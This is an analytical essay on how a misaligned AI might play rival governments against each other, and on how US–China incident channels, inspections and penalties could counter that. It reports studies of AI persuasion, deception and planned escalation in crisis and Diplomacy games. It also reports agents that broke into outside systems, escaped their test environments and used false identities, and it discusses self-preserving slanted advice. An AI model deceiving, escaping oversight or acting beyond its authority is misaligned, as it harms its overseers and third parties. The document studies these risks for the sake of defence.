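*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to change their mind, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

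The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models also beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 5.6 points, and ordinary online workers by 8.2 points. In a later experiment, the models beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

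The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI was limited to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against it. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

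A misaligned AI could use the same method to give an official claims faster than anyone could check them. But a ministry has staff who can check claims, and it doesn't have to decide within 14 minutes. The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for the charity for seven years raised it by about 7 pence.

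Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a second donation. An AI inside a government could talk to the same officials every day, but nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about matters in which they had little or no stake. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced negotiators, politicians, or people the listener already trusts might do better than debaters. They also raise the possibility that a misaligned AI could influence the people who audit it, though they did not test this. There is strong evidence that AI can out-argue experts in short text conversations with the public, but it is still unknown whether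 it could talk a minister out of believing a rival's warning.

### Reading an opponent

To play one government off against another, an AI would need to know what each believes about the other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested a similar ability at King's College London by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

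Each turn, each model assessed its opponent and predicted its next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each option a number so that he could measure the models' predictions. The first use of nuclear weapons was 450, and all-out war was 1,000.

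In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Claude detected that GPT-5.2 repeatedly signalled stronger action than it took, and exploited this. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones went further, and its opponents never adjusted.

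The models were worse at noticing when an opponent was about to change its behavior. In one game with a deadline, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted a conventional attack on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Payne's second example, in which Gemini expected a nuclear threat and suffered an all-out attack, is less convincing. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, which was fairly close to Gemini's forecast, but a random accident in the simulation turned it into an attack.

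The simulation sometimes created an accident by replacing a model's action with a more aggressive one and telling only that model. In several games, Claude reasoned that because its opponent did not know about the accident, the accident could provide cover for a deliberate escalation. This behaviour was the most relevant to misattribution, because it shows that at least one model can recognise a false belief about its intentions and plan to use it.

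Payne describes the models' deception as spontaneous, which seems too strong to me. The models had to choose a public signal and a private action separately, and one of the two leaders they played was described as cunning and unpredictable. Payne points out that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the roles did not determine the style, but separating the signal from the action still made bluffing an obvious option.

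### Nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games

The study became famous for finding that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 out of 21. In the headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the figure refers to threats, but in Payne's statement further down it refers to actual use. Both are correct, because both sides also made nuclear threats or shows of force in 95 per cent of games.

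A game counts towards the 95 per cent even if only one side used one such weapon. Claude used at least one in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. According to an online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model chose nuclear strikes on military targets, or more severe action, in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

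The same critique objects to the 46 accidents, each of which made an action more aggressive. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident and once because Gemini chose it.

The scoring may matter even more. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate, whereas real leaders also have to live in their country afterwards. The scoring also makes it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, a result Payne finds alarming.

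Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such abstract games give limited insight into real escalation. Keay ran hundreds of simulations of more concrete crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and found that nuclear use usually stayed limited and rarely brought a clear victory. But he required his model to weigh escalation against restraint, which may have made it escalate less. Together, the two studies suggest that how readily a model uses nuclear weapons depends a great deal on how researchers set up the crisis. Neither Payne's games nor Keay's published summary includes a comparison with people playing under the same rules.

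Another objection is that leaders would never let an AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes this argument and notes that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 to keep the decision under human control. Payne does not expect leaders to give it up either. He told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would keep to this limit. The Soviet Union built a system to automate part of a retaliatory launch, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to do something similar.

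A misaligned AI could exploit a crisis without launch authority by slanting the advice that leaders receive. Payne's games didn't test this, because each model played to win for one of the two states, and there was no third party that could gain from their conflict.

The most worrying finding for a host state is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when the scenario set a deadline. It used them in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It also lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of eight games with a deadline. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne cannot be certain that they caused the change. Still, a government that tested an AI in calm conditions might learn little about the advice it would give in the last hours of an ultimatum.

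### Making and breaking alliances

Alliances require at least three players, and Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, has seven. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's Cicero played the game at a human level in 2022, but only after special training, and later analysis attributed its success mainly to strategy rather than to what it said to other players.

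In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose models play the board game Diplomacy without training them for it. In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The researchers report that the models made promises, schemed and betrayed one another, though no one had trained them to. Larger models generally did better, but the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, so the models were far from expert.

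OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other players while building a large army, even though players usually turn against whoever is growing strongest. A third party would find this skill useful. But o3's alliances may also have limited its score. It clearly outscored Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, when the players could not talk, but the two scored about the same when negotiation was allowed. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 became reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, it was a less ruthless partner than the theory of divide and rule would predict.

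In another experiment, the researchers set up a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and asked various models playing Turkey to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake command that the other players were told they had to obey shifted their loyalties more than twice as far as the best of these tactics. All the targets were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, so the result may mainly show how gullible that model is. It still raises the possibility that a hostile AI could manipulate a government's AI advisers more easily than its officials.

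Instructions also made a large difference. When the researchers told Devstral-Small to play much more aggressively, it won nine games out of ten instead of three. The betrayals in these games may therefore reflect what people asked for, or the model's prediction of how a good Diplomacy player would act, more than a settled tendency to betray.

Other games suggest that models will deceive but often do it badly. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) studied 1,100 rounds of Among Us, a game in which impostors try to avoid being identified by the rest of the crew. The AI impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers instead of outright lies. They became more evasive under pressure, but this rarely helped them win. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models easily break public promises when doing so is in their interest.

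*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a set-up closer to the politics of containing an AI. Several AI agents represent organisations that negotiate repeatedly, and one agent secretly prefers that they never reach an agreement. A misaligned AI advising one of the governments negotiating its shutdown would be in much the same position. As the title suggests, the other parties may know whom to trust and still fail to agree. But the researchers gave the saboteur its role, so it didn't choose to sabotage the talks.

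These games show that ordinary models can form alliances and betray their allies when the rules reward it. No one knows how well they could do this against experienced diplomats, over months and with real consequences.

### Acting outside authorised limits

The best evidence on this point comes from unplanned incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test. In test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, agents pressured a real software maintainer while using false identities. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had left their test environment and gained access to three companies (Limbago, 2026, *When AI Escapes*). The Medicare break-in described earlier is another such incident.

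METR investigated why the OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face and found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scoring them. Their behavior fits this report's definition of misalignment, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to pursue that aim by breaking into another company. But it is very different from seeking political power. An agent that cares about its score on one test has no obvious reason to seek a foreign protector, and may have no reason to avoid being shut down after the test.

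Limbago describes a dispute about whether such agents are truly rogue. Some point to the safeguards the agents got around, while others say the agents were only gaming a task humans had designed badly. The distinction matters for prevention, since a better-designed task might have avoided the break-in, but it would matter much less to a foreign government that had just found an intruder in its network.

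The incident in Britain may be more relevant to the scenario than the break-ins, because an AI looking for a host would have to approach people and would probably have to mislead them about what it was and what it wanted. Agents have now used false identities with a real person outside a laboratory game. No agent is publicly known to have done so to influence a government.

The willingness to exceed limits is therefore the best established of the dispositions the scenario requires. Nobody had asked these agents to attack outsiders, whereas deception was an expected part of play in the games described earlier.

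### Coordinating with other AI systems

The Hugging Face breach is also the clearest case of AI agents working together without permission. According to METR, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They were all taking the same kind of test, so they had more in common than two systems built by rival countries might.

Payne's games between copies of the same model offer some evidence on the earlier theory that similar reasoning alone could lead AI systems to cooperate. The two copies of GPT-5.2 were restrained for 40 turns, and neither went beyond nuclear threats. The game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and one copy had won by the seventh. The copies of Gemini also escalated quickly.

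This result doesn't refute the theory. The models' notes refer to the opponent as a state, so the models may not have known they were facing copies of themselves. One side could gain territory only if the other lost it, so they had little reason to cooperate. But the result does show that two identical models can fight fiercely if people put them on opposite sides, which rival governments would certainly try to do.

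*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) examined models that had reasons to form groups. Across 2,400 episodes with three kinds of model, it found that a particular way of prompting them made their coalitions significantly more stable. If stable cooperation still depends on such prompting, models on opposite sides might struggle to sustain it in secret. No study described here has tested whether systems from rival countries would collude against the people they work for.

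### Having a long-term goal

An AI that wanted to use a host state to gain power would have to pursue that goal for months, through many unrelated tasks, and hide it from people looking for it. The OpenAI agents were interested in their scores on the test they were taking at the time. In the crisis games, the models pursued victory for up to 40 turns, but they did so because Payne had given them a country to lead.

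GPT-5.2 avoided escalation even though the rules did not require it to, and it lost game after game as a result. Payne suspects that it learned this restraint in training, when people rewarded it for answers that seemed harmless. Under a deadline it was less restrained, but it still tried to limit its nuclear strikes to military targets and never chose all-out war. Training can evidently give a model a preference that affects its behaviour in situations its developers may not have had in mind.

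Still, OpenAI would presumably approve of its model's reluctance to start nuclear wars, so this is hardly a misaligned goal. Payne cannot prove that training caused the reluctance, because he has no access to the details of that training. The preference was also plainly visible in the model's private notes. None of these studies provides evidence that a current system has a hidden political goal that persists across tasks.

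### Exploiting a rivalry on purpose

No AI system is publicly known to have recognised a rivalry between states and deliberately exploited it. In the results above, the models that persuaded people had been told to, and the agents that ignored their limits were not playing governments off against each other. To exploit a rivalry in this way, a single system would have to combine these abilities for a purpose of its own.

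To test for this more directly, researchers could have one model write intelligence summaries for both sides of a simulated dispute, without telling it to favour either. In half the runs, the model would learn that the two sides plan to replace it if they settle the dispute. In the other half, it would learn that it will stay in use whatever happens. If its summaries were equally alarming in both halves, the cause would probably be ordinary error, as with the chatbot that invented a Chinese weapons shipment. If they were more alarming only when a settlement would lead to its replacement, that would be the first real evidence of the behaviour this scenario depends on. A reassuring result would be weaker evidence than a worrying one, because a model that recognised the test might behave well in both halves.

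## What rivals can do without trusting each other

Governments that distrust each other can still cooperate if each can check what the other does, or if each benefits from keeping its own side of the bargain even when the other cheats. Six measures might meet one of these conditions, and they obstruct different ways a misaligned AI could gain from the rivalry.

| Measure | What it mainly obstructs | What it depends on |
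|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Misattribution | The sender knows what its AI did |
| Help with attribution | Misattribution and false excuses | Records that nobody has altered |
| Inspection of data centres | Secret hosting | The host lets inspectors in |
| Agreed refusal to host | The AI's offer to one side | Agreement on which systems to refuse |
| Penalties for hosts | The AI's offer to one side | Somebody finds the copy |
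| Shared access to safer systems | The AI's offer to one side | The supplier keeps supplying |

None of these measures targets AI systems that collude across a border. Inspectors might find signs of collusion by chance, but an incident channel could make collusion easier if officials on both sides let AI systems write and interpret the messages. People would need to run the channel themselves and take their facts from records that no AI agent can edit.

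### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first discussed an emergency channel for AI under President Biden. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The Trump administration showed little interest in such talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments.

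On 20 September 2026, four days before Xi Jinping was expected to meet Trump in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met a Chinese team led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security (LB.ua, *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ*, 2026). The Americans left out chip controls, which had dominated the 2024 talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so the officials who discussed runaway AI were the ones who negotiate tariffs.

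On 25 September the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It said the two presidents preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry used the older term in its statement the next day. The ministry calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which would cover risks and benefits and meet again in November (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). On 28 September a ministry spokesman said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026)).

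Bessent added on 10 November that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident, and that he expected them to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what either side should do after an alert.

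Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). A day earlier he had told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

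The next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Three days before that, a column in the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggested that the two sides should next discuss what developers have to do before releasing a system.

### What would trigger a notice

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger is an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare break-in would count under Triolo's test but probably not under Chan's.

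A low threshold for reporting could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them. But a threshold based on damage would exclude harmless break-ins that look like preparation for an attack, which are the most likely to cause misattribution. A better rule might be to report any unauthorised entry into the other government's systems, even if the intruder only looked around.

A government also can't report what its own companies haven't told it. Triolo thinks both countries would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which incidents to share with each other.

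Three exercises in Europe suggest that governments would find even the domestic part hard. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercises, which RAND Europe developed with two AI institutes for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played a cabinet facing a wave of cyberattacks. The attackers were criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model that the players' government had publicly backed and funded.

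The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They couldn't assess the model independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting a failure and damaging a company the state regarded as a strategic asset. In the second half, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressing one developer no longer helped. The players wanted help from other countries but were unsure whether to share intelligence with potential adversaries, and negotiations were too slow for the crisis.

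The exercises dealt with criminals rather than a misaligned AI, and nobody played a rival power. They still suggest that a government may be able to say very little through an incident channel in the first days of a crisis. The officials were reluctant to act against FlowGPT's developer even though its model was plainly helping criminals, and a state hosting a misaligned AI would probably hesitate longer if that AI was defending its networks.

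### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

Shortly before the September summit, two members of a dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University published proposals for preventing an AI accident from starting a war. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed forbidding AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems by itself. He also proposed protecting energy, finance and healthcare.

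Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, a government could claim to have kept control because an officer approved every target, while its rival could claim the same because an officer switched on a system that then chose thousands. The understanding reached in Shenzhen lacks such a definition. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.

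These limits would keep AI systems that follow orders from starting a war by accident. A misaligned system might ignore them, so they would have to be physically enforced, for example with attack software that will not run until a person unlocks it. The limits could also make a rogue AI's attack on nuclear command systems look even more like one that humans ordered, if both governments believe that only humans can order such an attack.

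For such cases Jiang proposes a military hotline, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The two militaries already have a crisis line, but Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials won't talk to the United States until their leaders have decided how to respond, which can take days. This delay would make a hotline least useful in the most urgent cases, although leaders could authorise some routine replies in advance. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

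### What Washington and Moscow agreed in 1963 and 1971

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important message from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct teleprinter link, and they used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, President Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could check this by watching the aircraft.

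An agreement of September 1971 went further by requiring each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The side that owned the weapon would try to make it harmless or destroy it. Both sides also promised to report signs of interference with their missile-warning systems and to announce certain missile tests in advance.

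Neither agreement required trust or inspectors. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and each could check some of the other's messages with its own radar and satellites. The 1971 agreement is a good model for AI incidents because it covers unauthorised acts and obliges the owner to do something about them. But a government usually knows where its nuclear weapons are, whereas OpenAI needed nearly eight weeks to discover what its agent had done in Australia. A state might well want to keep a rival's stray AI, too, whereas the Soviet Union was not hoping to keep stray American warheads.

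### One incident, step by step

Suppose an American company asks an AI agent to collect data on electricity prices, and the agent breaks into a Chinese grid operator's server. The operator's staff notice two days later and trace the connection to a data centre in Virginia. Beijing sends a message through the channel with the time of the break-in, the network addresses involved and a copy of a file the intruder left behind.

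American officials ask the company that owns the data centre to identify who was using those machines, and the company finds the agent's records. Within a week, the officials reply that an AI agent did it without orders and that the company has stopped it. They send the task the company gave the agent, a list of every command it ran on the Chinese server, and a description of the flaw that let it in.

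This is much quicker than in Australia, because the victim noticed and could tell the Americans what to look for. So a channel can be useful for asking questions as well as for confessing.

Beijing can compare the list of commands with its own server's records. If the Americans list a command that the Chinese staff had missed, that is good evidence that they are being honest. But Beijing can't tell whether the harmless task was genuine or written by an intelligence agency as cover.

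AI companies could remove some of this doubt in advance by sending the other government a hash of their agents' records every day. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work out the file from the hash. Beijing could later use the hashes to check that nobody had rewritten the records after its complaint. It would still have to consider whether the records were accurate when the company stored them, since the agent might have tampered with them first.

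Disclosure is risky, however, because the reply shows Beijing how an American agent can break into a particular kind of server. Until the software's maker repairs the flaw, Chinese hackers could use it against others. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, and Chan suggests starting with technical details that reveal little. The Americans could also give the maker time to prepare a repair before describing the flaw, though Beijing might then suspect them of using the delay to invent a story.

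A state could benefit from false notices in several ways. Beijing might report a break-in that never happened to learn which company's machines Washington searches and how quickly it can trace an AI agent. A state preparing a cyberattack could delay the response by describing the first signs of the attack as an accident under investigation. A spy agency that has been caught could blame an AI.

### When "rogue AI" is an excuse

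It is hard to encourage honest confessions without also encouraging false ones. Suppose that a state loses 8 points when its rival blames it for a deliberate break-in, and that the rival notices half of all break-ins. A state whose AI has broken in by accident can expect to lose 4 points by keeping quiet, so it will confess only if it would lose less than 4 by confessing. A state caught spying will claim that an AI did it whenever it would lose less than 8 by doing so and the claim seems likely to be believed. A penalty below 4 would therefore encourage both the honest confession and the false one.

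The governments could avoid this by penalizing late notices more heavily than early ones. A notice sent before the victim complains might carry a penalty of only 2, while a later one would carry a penalty of 9, because the sender would have to pay compensation, hand over full records and suspend the model. The honest state would then confess early. The spy could also confess early, but only by exposing an operation that the victim might never have noticed. Once caught, it would gain nothing by sending a late notice, because the penalty would be worse than accepting the blame. Competition authorities use a similar approach when they reduce the fine for the first company to report a cartel.

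These numbers are invented. Under the rule, an honest state whose companies are slow to notice what their agents have done would face the same terms as a state that spies. For example, OpenAI would have been too late if the Australians had noticed the break-in within eight weeks. The rule would give governments a good reason to make developers watch their agents more closely, but until developers did so, some innocent states might prefer to say nothing.

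### A host that wants to keep the system

An incident channel works when both governments would rather know the truth than fight over a mistake. A state that knowingly hosts a misaligned AI has no such interest. It won't report the AI's presence, and if its rival sends a warning, it can acknowledge the warning and keep the AI running. The warning does leave a record, so the host can't later claim it wasn't warned. That might matter to other governments deciding whether to support sanctions.

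Inspectors could look for the system directly. Its developer could give them the hash of the model's weights, and they could check whether any file in a foreign data centre has the same hash. This would reveal almost nothing about the host's other models. But a little extra training changes the weights and therefore the hash, so inspectors might also have to prompt the models they find and compare the outputs with the original's, which is much more intrusive.

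They would need to inspect repeatedly. Suppose a state has 50 large data centres, one of which contains the AI, and inspectors choose five at random every three months. They have a 10 per cent chance of visiting the right one each time, and a chance of 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent, of visiting it at least once in two years. If they recognise the AI only half the time when they are in the right building, the chance of finding it falls to about 34 per cent. An AI that could move between data centres before the inspectors arrived would reduce that chance further.

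The host can also refuse. In 1993 North Korea refused to let international inspectors into two sites where they thought it was hiding evidence about its plutonium, and announced that it would leave the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The refusal confirmed many people's suspicions, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. A state that has already agreed to inspections has more to lose by refusing, because it has to break a promise in public. That promise would be easier to get before any state has a particular system to hide.

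### Making a refusal worth keeping

An agreement not to host condemned systems would have to specify who can condemn one. If a developer's word were enough, the United States could condemn any American model that China had stolen, just to stop China from using it. The agreement could require the accuser to switch off its own copies first, a sacrifice that others could verify and that would make its accusation more credible.

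Governments would also be tempted to break the agreement. In the earlier auction example, a state gained 6 by taking the AI at a price of 4 while its rival refused. If inspectors have a 57 per cent chance of finding the AI, the penalty has to exceed 6/0.57, or about 10.5, to outweigh that gain. If their chance is only 34 per cent, the penalty has to be almost 18. A state that expects that its rival would take the AI if it did not would also avoid a loss of 6 by taking it. Its total gain would be 12, and the penalty would have to exceed 21 even with a 57 per cent chance of detection.

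Offering states a safer system can reduce the penalty needed to deter them from hosting the AI. Suppose that states which refuse the AI get free access to another model worth 5 to them. A state that expects its rival to refuse now gains only 1 by hosting, so a penalty of 2 is enough to deter it. This is why the United States combines offers with penalties in the AI Futures Project's scenario, though some states there still reject the offer because they fear depending on the United States.

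These measures can support one another. Inspections make penalties more effective, and shared access gives states something to lose if they keep inspectors out. Even together, the measures work least well against an isolated state that wants the AI for its own conflict.

### Keeping a lead instead

Some American officials would rather rely on superior technology than on promises from Beijing. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage.

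There is a reasonable case for this. Undetected cheating can make agreements fail, while better models can find and repair weaknesses whether or not China keeps its word. A leader also has more to offer countries that turn a misaligned AI away. Restrictions on chip sales reduce how many copies of a stolen model a foreign host could run, and the United States tightened those restrictions three days before the summit.

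But a lead protects a country mainly from other countries' models. The leading country is the most likely to build the first really dangerous system, and its models are the most worth stealing. The further ahead it gets, the more its rivals have to gain from an AI that offers to help them catch up. China may also keep competing despite American superiority. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said at a panel discussion that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

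A lead is also compatible with the more modest agreements. The United States would lose little of its advantage by telling China that an American agent had broken into a Chinese server, and Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. Inspections are harder to reconcile with a lead, because they might expose the methods that produced it. Chip restrictions also strain relations with Beijing, which sees many of them as attempts to preserve American dominance. A government that wants both a lead and China's help against a runaway AI may have to decide which restrictions are worth the strain.
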